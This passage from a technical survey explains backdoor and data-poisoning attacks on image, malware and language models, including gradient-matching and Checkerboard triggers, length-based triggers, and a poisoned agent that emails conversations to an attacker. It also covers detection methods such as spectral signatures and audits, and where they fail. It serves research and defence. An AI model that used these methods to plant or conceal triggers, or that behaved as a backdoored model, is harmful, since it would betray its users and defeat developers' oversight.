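The poisoning rate is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. At a constant rate of 1 per cent, the label-consistent attack succeeded in 4 per cent of trials with 200 poisoned images among 20,000, and in 92 per cent with 500 among 50,000. Clean-label attackers also usually have to supply pictures of the target class, which limits how much of the data they can poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, a tenth of one class is only 0.01 per cent of the data.

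Matching internal features fails when the victim trains the whole network from scratch, since no layer stays fixed. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, match gradients instead. The attacker works out the gradient, ∇L_adv, that triggered source pictures with the target label would produce, and then adjusts correctly labelled pictures until their own gradient, ∇L_train, points the same way. The quantity to minimise is

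1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

which is 0 when the two directions agree. Training on the adjusted pictures then moves the parameters much as mislabelled ones would. The attacker has to compute all this on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the victim's, and retrain it several times along the way because the gradients change as the model learns.

The attack succeeded on 85 per cent of triggered pictures from the chosen source class with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and on 25 per cent with 50. Souri and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 16, twice the limit in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, so their results are not directly comparable.

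### Making the trigger easier to learn

Zeng and colleagues compute the trigger instead of starting from an arbitrary one, as the attacks described so far do. They use a surrogate model to search for a faint pattern that pushes pictures towards the inside of the target class, so the trigger itself resembles evidence for the label. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some public images of a similar kind, but nothing from the other classes. Someone who contributes their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset would have enough.

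On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, poisoning 0.05 per cent of the data gave a success rate of 85.81 per cent. Earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72 per cent with the same share of poisoned data. However, the attacker cannot choose the trigger freely and has to train a surrogate. A pattern built to resemble a class may also fool an unpoisoned model to some extent, so the comparison that Shen and colleagues recommend is especially important here.

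Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, do without the surrogate. They reason that a network will easily pick up a pattern that is rare in natural images. If Σ describes how pixel values vary together in such images, then adding a pattern δ at strength α separates the altered images from the originals by

(α²/2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

This is large when δ points in a direction where natural images vary little. The attacker doesn't know Σ, but neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. Yang and colleagues therefore score a pattern mainly by the sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over neighbouring pixels, where each g lies between −1 and 1. Two pixels can differ by at most 2, and a chessboard pattern of +1 and −1 reaches that limit for every pair of neighbours. It therefore has the highest possible sum, and the attacker needs no data or search to find it.

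On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 10 out of 255, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images gave a success rate of 95.72 per cent. Poisoning a single image gave 74.41 per cent. An unpoisoned model assigned the target label to at most 5.20 per cent of the same triggered pictures, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poison. Generating the poisoned images took less than a tenth of a second, while most of the methods that train or optimise something took between about 1,000 and 100,000 seconds.

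Yang and colleagues report success rates below 1 per cent for several rival attacks, including Narcissus, but they tested them with the same 20 images and the same faint changes, much tighter limits than some were designed for. The theory also doesn't explain why horizontal stripes succeeded 58 per cent of the time and vertical ones 84 per cent, since both score equally well on neighbour differences in a square image.

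The low poisoning rate can be misleading on larger tasks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Checkerboard needed 520 poisoned images for 84 per cent success. That is 0.4 per cent of the data but 40 per cent of the target class, far more than a typical source supplied in the Google search. Vision transformers were also harder to backdoor. With 20 poisoned images, the attack success rates on two transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were 50 and 36 per cent.

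### Faint triggers and triggers that change with the input

A faint trigger is harder to see, but the model needs more poisoned images to learn it. Instead of a black-and-white corner pattern, Turner and colleagues slightly lightened and darkened the same pixels, by 16 to 64 out of 255. The attack no longer worked with 75 poisoned images, but it did with 300. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, using the full-strength pattern on test images succeeded almost always, which fits the logistic calculation above.

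Gao and colleagues observe that invisible triggers resemble added noise, so methods that remove noise may defeat them. Results for Checkerboard support this. Blurring the test images slightly had little effect, but a stronger blur cut the attack's success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 10 and 13 per cent on the ImageNet subset. The attacker can counter this with a coarser pattern of two-by-two-pixel blocks, but has to plan for the blur before the victim trains the model. With 100 poisoned images instead of 20, the coarser pattern raised the CIFAR-10 success rate under the stronger blur to between 51 and 71 per cent.

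Other triggers change each image x differently, so the trigger function becomes τ(x) = x + g(x), where g(x) is the change. An attacker can warp the image slightly, so that the changes follow its edges, or hide a message in the pixel values. Most defences that Gao and colleagues reviewed in 2020 rely on the trigger being the same pattern in the same place in every image, which is not true of these triggers.

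Varying triggers have drawbacks too. The BAAT attack uses an image-editing model to change an attribute of what the picture shows. In Yang and colleagues' tests it succeeded 93 per cent of the time on the ImageNet subset but only 35 per cent on CIFAR-10, and its pictures differed much more from the originals than Checkerboard's did. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the lowest poisoning rate at which various attacks exceed 90 per cent success. WaNet, which warps the image, needs 10 per cent, and BadNets needs 7 per cent. Their own attack, which optimises a faint pattern on a surrogate model, needs at most 0.01 per cent. But Turner and colleagues found the BadNets method very effective on CIFAR-10 at 0.15 per cent, so these minimum rates depend heavily on the set-up.

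### Traces in the internal features

A poisoned picture that looks normal can still stand out inside the network. A network that relies on the trigger has to represent it strongly, and this sets the poisoned examples apart from the rest of their class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a test that the victim can run on the training data:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the internal features R(xᵢ) of every example.
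2. For each label, subtract the class average R̄ and find the direction v along which the remaining features vary most.
3. Give each example the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest amount of poison expected, and train again.

The same procedure finds nothing when applied to the raw pixels, because ordinary pictures of one class differ from each other too much. Tran and colleagues also prove when the separation is large enough. Let ε be the share of poison in the class, σ² an upper limit on the variance of clean and of poisoned features in any direction, and μ_D and μ_W their averages. The direction v reliably separates the two groups if

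‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With 10 per cent poison, the test is guaranteed to work if the averages lie about 8σ apart. The guarantee weakens quickly as the poison becomes scarcer. Checkerboard's 20 images make up 0.4 per cent of their class, which raises the distance needed for the guarantee to about 39σ, though the test can succeed at smaller distances.

Tran and colleagues tried the method on mislabelled poison. In one experiment they added 500 plane images carrying the trigger, labelled as birds, to the 5,000 bird images, and the trigger worked 89.8 per cent of the time. The method removed all but 7 of the planes. After retraining, the trigger worked 1.5 per cent of the time, close to the 1.2 per cent for an unpoisoned network. When they added 250 planes instead, 57 remained, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

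The hidden-trigger attack largely escaped the test. For each of ten pairs of classes, Saha and colleagues used the test to remove 135 pictures from a class with 800 clean and 100 poisoned ones. Removing pictures at random would catch about 15 poisoned ones. The test caught none in eight of the pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. In the eight pairs, the poisoned pictures were evidently less unusual than many clean ones. One likely reason is that the victim retrained only the last layer, so the earlier layers never learned to amplify the trigger.

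Later methods of detecting poisoned examples did no better against Checkerboard. PoisonSpot, a 2025 method designed for clean-label poison, tracks how each example influences the parameters during training. Yang and colleagues found that it flagged 5 per cent of the poisoned images but 74 per cent of the clean ones.

### Success against detection in malware classifiers

An unusual trigger can be easy for a model to learn, but it may also be easy to find. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. Their classifiers use more than 2,000 numerical features of a Windows program to decide whether it is malicious. The attacker sets 17 to 19 of these features to chosen values in harmless files, which keep their correct label, "benign". A classifier trained on these files should then also label malware with the same values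 as benign. The trigger is "hidden" if its values do not look odd next to those of other files.

Utomo and colleagues kept the features fixed and varied only their values. They poisoned 1 per cent of the data and ran Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm that flags unusual data points, to see how much of the poison it would remove. The figures are averages of three runs on two datasets, EMBER 2018 and EMBER 2024.

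| Values used as the trigger | 2018: success | 2018: poison removed | 2024: success | 2024: poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Values with little influence that often occur together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Values from typical benign files | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

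The success rates come from models trained without the filter. A victim who used the filter would remove all of the poison that has the rarest values, so that attack would fail despite its success rate of 98 or 99 per cent. With the values in the middle rows, the attack succeeds somewhat less often in most cases, but the filter misses most of the poison. Two other filters, one based on spectral signatures, showed the same general pattern.

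In these tests the attacker also picked harmless files that resemble malware. This corresponds to the first remedy, because the ordinary features of such files are weaker evidence of the label. On the 2024 data, the choice of files mattered more than the trigger values. With randomly chosen files, the rarest values succeeded only 15.7 per cent of the time, and the filter still caught all the poisoned files. Utomo and colleagues changed the numerical features directly, whereas a real attacker would have to build working programs with the chosen values.

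## From 2020: triggers that fire by accident or fail to fire

Most of the success rates cited so far come from tests in which software added an exact copy of the trigger to each input. In practice, a camera may see a sticker at an angle or out of focus, a website may compress the picture, and someone typing a trigger phrase may change or omit a word. For the backdoor to be useful, the model has to respond to the trigger despite such changes, but ignore hats, stickers and phrases in other people's inputs that resemble it. Doing both is hard because a distorted trigger and a look-alike can differ from the original by the same amount.

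### Why a model learns a region around the trigger

In the logistic model used above, the trigger feature s was either 0 or 1. Suppose it can take any value in between, depending on how closely something in the picture resembles the trigger. The attacker's sticker might score 0.8 when seen at an angle, and a different sticker of the same colour might score 0.5. For a dog photograph whose ordinary features give log-odds of −4, the log-odds of "bird" are still z = −4 + w·s. The model then assigns these probabilities to "bird":

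| Resemblance to the trigger, s | w = 5 | w = 7 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 (another sticker) | 18% | 38% | 73% |
| 0.8 (trigger at an angle) | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 (exact trigger) | 73% | 95% | 99.8% |

With w = 7, the exact trigger works well but the tilted one is less reliable. An attacker who wants the tilted sticker to work almost every time needs w to be about 10, but then the other sticker usually fires the backdoor too.

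Ordinary poisoned data doesn't prevent this. Clean photographs have s near 0 and poisoned ones have s = 1, so a rule that switches to "bird" anywhere in between fits the data. Further training also widens the region, because it increases w and so moves the point where the answer flips, s = 4/w, towards 0.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues report a similar gradual switch in a real network. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch backdoor and calculated the average shift that the patch causes in the network's internal features. They then moved the features of clean pictures along that direction in small steps. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7 per cent at the start to about 90 per cent after 60 per cent of the distance and almost 100 per cent at the end. A logistic curve with a weight of about 8 passes through all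 three points. The probability varied a good deal from picture to picture between 30 and 70 per cent of the distance.

Abad and colleagues call a trigger robust if it still works after most small changes δ to the picture:

P(f(τ(x) + δ) = t) ≥ 1 − η for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with η small

Any trigger that has to survive compression or resizing must meet a condition like this. Most of the altered versions τ(x) + δ then also work as triggers, so a robust trigger always comes with many others that the attacker did not choose.

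### Triggers that people can wear

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues ran the most thorough early test with real objects in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap objects. They then chose an object and relabelled some of the photographs showing it as a target person, so that the relabelled photographs made up 25 per cent of the training data. With this data they retrained the last two layers of each of three networks that had already learned to recognise other faces. The success rates are averages over all ten possible targets.

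| Attack success rate | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

With the first six objects, clean accuracy stayed between 90 and 100 per cent, but with earrings it fell to 63 per cent on DenseNet. The earrings failed because people wear them beside the face, and the networks had learned to rely mainly on the face itself. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, their success rate on VGG16 rose from 69 to 99 per cent. The sunglasses' rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent when they were moved down to the neck. The networks apparently associated the target's name with facial features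 in the poisoned photographs rather than with the earrings, which led them to misidentify people in clean photographs.

Sunglasses and bandanas, which were among the better triggers, kept working on blurred, compressed or noisy photographs, even when the distortion made the network worse at recognising ordinary faces. In new videos filmed in a different place, the bandana worked 95 per cent of the time. Poisoned photographs with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas also produced backdoors that the real objects could activate. Chen and colleagues had found digital examples insufficient in 2017, but they used a far smaller share of poisoned data.

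To test for false triggers, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers wearing 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50 per cent of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often.

The sunglasses backdoor was much more specific. The 26 accessories activated it 20 per cent of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the training data included correctly labelled images that resembled the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues removed these three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50 per cent. How specific the trigger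 was therefore depended on the victim's clean data, which an attacker who only contributes some examples may never see.

Everyday objects used as triggers do make the poison harder to find. Tran and colleagues' spectral-signature test identified only 41 to 45 per cent of the poisoned photographs, and removing those before retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than 2 per cent. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the network's features for these objects overlap with those for ordinary photographs. But ordinary photographs are then also likely to contain things that resemble the trigger, which could set it off by accident.

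### Phrases whose fragments fire alone

Parts of the trigger sentence could also activate the backdoor in the film-review classifier described earlier. Yang and colleagues, who built it, examined the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the result. When a review contained the whole trigger sentence, the final layer put nearly all its attention there. When a review contained only a fragment, the fragment's words together still received a large share. This suggests that the network adds up evidence from individual trigger words and activates the backdoor once there is enough, although attention weights are only a rough guide to what causes an output.

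An attacker can avoid accidental firing by using a rare, meaningless word that ordinary users would never type, but the operator can easily filter out such a word. One filter deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure how much more natural the text becomes. In Yang and colleagues' test, the rare trigger word always ranked among the most suspicious tenth of the words. The long sentence was much harder for the filter to spot because it reads like normal English, which is also why reviewers write parts of it by chance.

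### Adding near-misses with correct labels

The attacker's usual remedy is to add training examples that contain something close to the trigger but keep their correct labels. The volunteers with eyeglasses had supplied such examples by accident. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled with their real names. This greatly reduced the false triggers from the 26 accessories but did not eliminate them.

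In the logistic model, near-misses help by lowering the trigger's weight. A dog photograph with s = 0.5 and the label "dog" does this whenever the model favours "bird". For the trigger to give "bird" a probability of at least 95 per cent, w must be at least 6.9, and for a look-alike to give it at most 5 per cent, w·s must be no more than about 1.1. But a single weight can meet both conditions only if s is below about 0.15, which rules out anything that looks much like the trigger. To reject closer look-alikes, the network has to learn a second feature that the trigger has and they lack, such as its exact outline, and a few near-misses may not be enough to learn it from.

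For text, Yang and colleagues use a trigger of several words that must all be present. They also create near-misses that each leave out one of the words, and add these to reviews with both labels, because a fragment that appeared with only one label would become a trigger for that label. A three-word trigger for a two-label classifier therefore needs six groups of near-misses for one group of poisoned reviews. The researchers report far fewer false triggers and a similar success rate. However, they use this data to change only the numbers that represent the trigger words in a finished model, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do.

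*BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies the remedy to images, in a version that needs only poisoned data. Half of the altered pictures carry the full trigger and the target label. The other half keep their correct labels and carry the trigger with a random 20 per cent blanked out. The attacker therefore has half as many pictures to plant the backdoor itself, for the same total number of altered pictures.

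Qiu and colleagues also propose a measure of specificity, which they call *exclusivity*. They search for the largest change to the trigger, δ_max, that still activates the backdoor, and compare it with δ_b, the largest change that the allowed range of pixel values permits:

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^((t_max − t_min)√N)

N is the number of pixels in the trigger, and t_min and t_max are the lowest and highest values a pixel can take. A score of 0 means even the largest possible change leaves the trigger working, and a score near 100 per cent means almost any change disables it. The following figures are averages over 100 triggered pictures from CIFAR-10, except the success rates, which come from the whole test.

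| Attack | Exclusivity before | Exclusivity with near-misses | Success before | Success with near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 0.0% | 84.6% | 100.0% | 99.98% |
| Blended (faint picture) | 1.0% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| ISSBA (faint, varies by input) | 22.0% | 23.7% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| IAD (visible, varies by input) | 6.2% | 29.7% | 99.9% | 97.0% |

The score for BadNets exaggerates the improvement because the exponent magnifies small differences. In another table, Qiu and colleagues report the size of the largest tolerated change directly, and it falls by only 14 per cent, from 7.76 to 6.68. The score also does not measure the share of realistic look-alikes that would fire the backdoor, because the search is for the most extreme change that still works.

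The more specific BadNets trigger still worked well under random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, lowered the success rate to 90.5 per cent, while clean accuracy dropped from 94.9 to 69.8 per cent. The network had learned to reject triggers with missing pieces without becoming as sensitive to noise. Near-misses can therefore reduce the conflict between robustness and specificity if the attacker knows which variations to allow and which to exclude. But they can also make the trigger less reliable. In a separate set of 256 smaller models, adding near-misses lowered the average success rate from 99.7 to 85.3 per cent.

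### Why a broad trigger is easier to find

Qiu and colleagues used those smaller models to test a detector that gives every model a suspicion score. Without near-misses, the detector scored a random backdoored model above a random clean one about 96 per cent of the time. With near-misses, this fell to 76 per cent. They attribute the drop to the narrower trigger. Many detectors look for any pattern that activates the backdoor, even if it isn't the attacker's exact one, and a narrower trigger leaves fewer such patterns to find.

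Searching finished models for triggers was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions of a US intelligence research programme, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). The programme also found that unpoisoned models can have "natural trojans", shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. A pattern that reliably changes a model's answer therefore does not prove that anyone poisoned the model.

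Abad and colleagues searched for *alternative triggers*, which look different from the original but activate the same backdoor. For each picture, they computed a change of up to 32 in each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, that raised the probability of the target label and shifted the network's internal features in the backdoor's direction. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, these changes succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, against 97.3 per cent for the original patch. One repair method reduced the original triggers' success to between 7 and 10 per cent, roughly the level of chance, but newly computed alternatives still succeeded 63 to 85 per cent of the time.

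Changes this large can often fool an unpoisoned network too, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that the backdoor is responsible. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they include the backdoor's direction in the search. Ordinary users are very unlikely to produce such changes, because each is computed for a single picture. When they instead looked for changes that would cause any error, Abad and colleagues found that the target label was among the least common wrong answers. Most pictures are evidently not close to the backdoor region, even though many patterns lead there. The size of the region alone therefore can't predict how often a backdoor fires by accident, because that also depends on what real inputs contain.

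### Requiring several words

An attacker can also make a text trigger more specific by requiring more words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tests triggers of one to five specialist words, which can appear anywhere in a query. The success rates below are for a 7-billion-parameter model with triggers about video streaming. The false trigger rates are for the same model on 5,000 general-purpose queries.

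| Words in the trigger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 94.3% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| False trigger rate | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers seem better in both respects, but the success rate is measured only on queries that contain every trigger word. Far more people will mention one streaming program than five particular terms in one question. If the attacker relies on ordinary users to supply the trigger, a longer one gives the backdoor fewer chances to fire.

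The low false trigger rates are also weak evidence that accidental triggers are rare. A rate of 0.1 per cent is about five of the 5,000 queries, too few to distinguish reliably between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. The test also leaves out queries close to the trigger. The clean training examples contained none of the trigger words, so they did not teach the model to respond only to the complete set. People who work in the targeted field often use some of these words, and could set off the backdoor by accident much more often than the test suggests.

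### Input length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, rather than any particular words. A language model needs information about the positions of its tokens to process their order, and it can learn to recognise long inputs from this information. The attacker adds fine-tuning examples that pair normal text above a certain length with the payload. In classification tests, 90 such examples gave an average success rate of 91 per cent, while an unpoisoned model chose the target label about 25 per cent of the time.

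Wen and colleagues checked that the model used position by changing only the position numbers in short texts, so that neighbouring tokens appeared to be two or three places apart. The model had given the target label to 24 per cent of the texts. This rose to 82 per cent with tokens two places apart and 100 per cent with tokens three places apart.

Filters that look for suspicious words can't detect a trigger based on input length. Wen and colleagues tried a filter that deletes words that seem out of place. At its strictest setting, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 90.5 per cent, but only because the deletions shortened the average input from 100 to about 90 tokens and took some inputs below the length threshold.

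When a backdoor is triggered by input length, the model does not learn the threshold exactly, because nearby positions have similar internal representations. One backdoor was meant to reveal the operator's hidden instructions whenever the input reached 64 tokens. It fired too early in 15 per cent of tests at 60 tokens, and it sometimes failed to fire until the input reached 67.

Adding near-misses just outside the trigger range makes the boundary sharper but lowers the highest success rate. The victim's own data can also lower the success rate if it contains inputs of the trigger length with normal answers. When the number of such examples rose from 20 to 100, the success rate of a trigger that required one exact length fell from 97 to 78 per cent. A trigger that covered every length above a threshold fell only from 98 to 95 per cent.

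Wen and colleagues then combined the length threshold with a rare word and trained the model to respond only when both were present. They included 300 examples with only the word and 300 that met only the length threshold, all with normal answers. The model still tended to respond to the word alone, because it is a much clearer signal than length. It learned the intended rule only after they added more examples that narrowly missed the length threshold.

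Ordinary users can set off a length trigger just by having a long conversation. Wen and colleagues simulated conversations with a model whose payload was an attempt, without being asked, to email the conversation to the attacker. The model produced the payload in 1 per cent of conversations below 500 tokens, 37 per cent of those between 500 and 700, and 78 per cent of longer ones, although there were only 32 in the last group. This helps an attacker who wants to harm users at random, because nobody has to insert the trigger. But anyone who has a long conversation may also notice the payload. A tester who suspects a length trigger can look for it by asking similar questions at different lengths and comparing the answers.

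### Accidental firings at scale

Even a false trigger rate of a fraction of a per cent produces many accidental firings in a widely used model, because it answers so many queries. Suppose a model receives a million ordinary queries while the attacker uses the trigger ten times. At a false trigger rate of 0.3 per cent, the backdoor fires by accident 3,000 times, so only about one firing in 300 is intended.

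Such a backdoor is also easy to discover by chance. If each test prompt has a probability q of producing the payload, the probability of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.003 and n = 1,000, this is 95 per cent. With a rate of 0.001 per cent, the calculation looks very different:

| | False trigger rate 0.3% | False trigger rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental firings per million queries | 3,000 | 10 |
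| Intended share of all firings, if ten are intended | 0.3% | 50% |
| Chance of at least one firing in 1,000 test prompts | 95% | 1% |
| Test prompts needed for a 95% chance | about 1,000 | about 300,000 |

An attacker would find it just as hard to confirm such a low rate. A test of 5,000 clean queries with no accidental firings would only rule out rates above about 0.06 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The attacker would also have to run this test on their own model instead of the victim's.

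The calculation assumes that testers recognise the payload when they see it, and that their prompts resemble real use. The second assumption often fails, because false triggers occur mostly in inputs that resemble the trigger. Suppose one real query in 200 contains a near-miss, and 60 per cent of those activate the backdoor. The overall rate is still 0.3 per cent, as before, but 1,000 test prompts without near-misses would not reveal the backdoor. A tester who happened to include the right near-miss in three prompts would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing the payload at least once.

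## From 2021: when the target is a written completion instead of a label

A classifier's payload is one of a fixed set of labels, so anyone testing the model can recognise it. A language model writes its answer, so an attacker who poisons its training data supplies a prompt and a whole completion. The payload can be almost anything the model can write, so both the attacker and the tester need a way to tell whether it has appeared.

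### The loss on a completion

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same loss as a classifier, added up over tokens. For a prompt x and a completion y of T tokens, it is

ℓ(x, y; θ) = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Each term is the loss of a classifier that takes the prompt and everything written so far as input and has every token in the model's vocabulary as a possible label. A poisoned example pairs τ(x), a prompt that contains the trigger, with a completion that shows the payload. Pretraining documents have no separate prompt, so the attacker writes a document in which the payload follows the trigger.

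The trigger matters most at the start of the payload. Suppose a model normally refuses dangerous requests, and a poisoned completion answers one. If the model gives the first word of the answer a probability of 0.018, that word has a loss of 4, and the push on the trigger's weight is close to its maximum, as it was for the dog labelled "bird". Once the answer has begun, the words already written make it likely to continue, and the trigger has little further effect. Training on the later words mostly teaches the model how that particular answer is phrased. This helps explain how a trigger of a few words can control a text of several hundred.

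### Fixed and open-ended payloads

A *fixed* payload, such as one particular sentence, is the same for every prompt. Gibberish is nearly as simple. The tokens differ each time, but the model only has to learn that after the trigger, almost any token may come next.

An *open-ended* payload has to suit the prompt. If the attacker wants the model to answer in German, or to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, every poisoned completion is different, and the model must learn what they have in common and apply it to prompts it has never seen.

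Researchers ask a judge, usually another language model, whether each completion shows the payload, because comparing the output with a stored answer no longer works for such payloads. A model that gave each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.99 would still reproduce the whole answer only 13 per cent of the time, and thousands of other answers would serve the attacker equally well. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early work on poisoning chatbots, describes its setting as question answering "with no ground-truth labels".

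The measured success rate then depends on the judge. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) checked their judge against 50 hand-labelled conversations. Its verdicts matched the labels in 45, and the other five were false positives. Such errors distort the false trigger rate most, because it should be close to zero. In one of their tests the judge counted 19 misfires in 100 conversations, and they estimate that the true number was closer to 13. Souly and colleagues used a judge for harmful answers, but for much of their work they chose a switch from English to German as the payload, which a tester can verify objectively.

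### Keeping the behaviour conditional

Suppose an attacker adds 100 dangerous questions to a fine-tuning set, all with the trigger and all with full answers. Training can lower the loss by linking the answers to the trigger, or by making the model more willing to answer dangerous questions in general. In the logistic model, let u be a shift that applies to every dangerous question and w the weight of the trigger. The log-odds of answering are

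z = −4 + u + w·s

Because s = 1 in every poisoned example, u and w receive the same updates and grow together. When z reaches 3, u and w are both 3.5, and the model answers 95 per cent of dangerous questions with the trigger. Without the trigger, z is −0.5 and the model still answers 38 per cent of them, which ordinary safety tests would quickly reveal.

Matched examples without the trigger prevent it. Training on a dangerous question with s = 0 and a refusal lowers u and leaves w unchanged, so only the trigger can account for the difference. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues include one such refusal for every poisoned example. The attacker may not need to supply the refusals, because a developer's own safety data contains them, much as the volunteers' eyeglasses happened to make the sunglasses trigger more specific. If the developer never trains against the payload,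 the attacker would have to add the matched examples.

It is unclear how often matched examples are essential. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that misbehave on many topics after training on narrow harmful data. Without the trigger, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when the training data didn't contrast triggered examples with normal ones. The trigger confined misbehaviour less well for financial advice than for sports. Reworded versions of the trigger still produced misbehaviour in 10.0 to 11.2 per cent of answers.

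*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a contrary result from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice. Each conversation had a trigger in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Adding a term to the loss that preserves the model's default behaviour confined the bad advice more closely to each of the four triggers tested, without weakening the advice. An attacker who controls only the data cannot use this method, because it requires changing the loss.

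### 2023: one phrase that works across many tasks

Early attacks on language models, such as the code-completion attack by Schuster and colleagues in 2021, each targeted a single task. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether a trigger planted in some tasks would work in others. They trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on a large collection of tasks, each with written instructions. Some developers accept public contributions to such collections.

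In the main experiment, the attacker wants any text that mentions a chosen name to count as positive. Wan and colleagues trained on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets and poisoned five of them. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 datasets that the model had not seen, which included product reviews, insults and hate speech. With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2 per cent of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8 per cent of these texts as positive.

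Correct labels worked less well, as they did for images. The success rate was 55.6 per cent with 100 poisoned examples and 77.6 per cent with 400. To choose the examples, Wan and colleagues started from a linear classifier much like the logistic model above. The best poison for that classifier repeats the trigger phrase and looks as negative as possible for a text labelled positive. These two properties correspond to the two remedies from the clean-label image attacks. With correct labels, the search finds texts that are barely positive.

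The payload in this experiment is still a label, although the model writes it out as a word. Wan and colleagues also tried to disrupt every kind of task, including translation and summarising, by poisoning examples from up to 72 of 756 training tasks. In one version, the poisoned completion was the trigger phrase itself. On new tasks, adding the phrase to the input lowered the poisoned model's score by an average of 39.3 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. But the model mostly did not repeat the phrase, and its answers averaged two characters, often a single letter. The attack did damage without teaching the model the intended completion, so most of its outputs would have counted as failures in a test for the exact payload.

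The number of tasks the poisoned examples came from mattered more than the number of examples. When 756 poisoned examples came from two tasks, the score fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than it did without poison. The same number spread over 36 tasks lowered it by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who can reach only one source of data may therefore struggle to plant a behaviour that carries over to other tasks.

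Larger models were more vulnerable in one experiment and less vulnerable in the other. The 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as likely as the 770-million one to classify negative texts as positive, but in the attack on all tasks the largest model lost 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9. The models also learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary tasks, unlike the image networks that learned the trigger early. After two passes through the data, the trigger name worked only 21.4 per cent of the time, while accuracy was already within 4.5 per cent of its final level.

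### 2025: the number of documents matters, not the share

Until 2025, researchers usually described the amount of poison in pretraining data as a percentage of the total. In one earlier experiment that Souly and colleagues cite, the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. Using a percentage makes large models look safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to write proportionally more.

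Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a gibberish payload of several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual data and ran everything three times, which gave 72 models.

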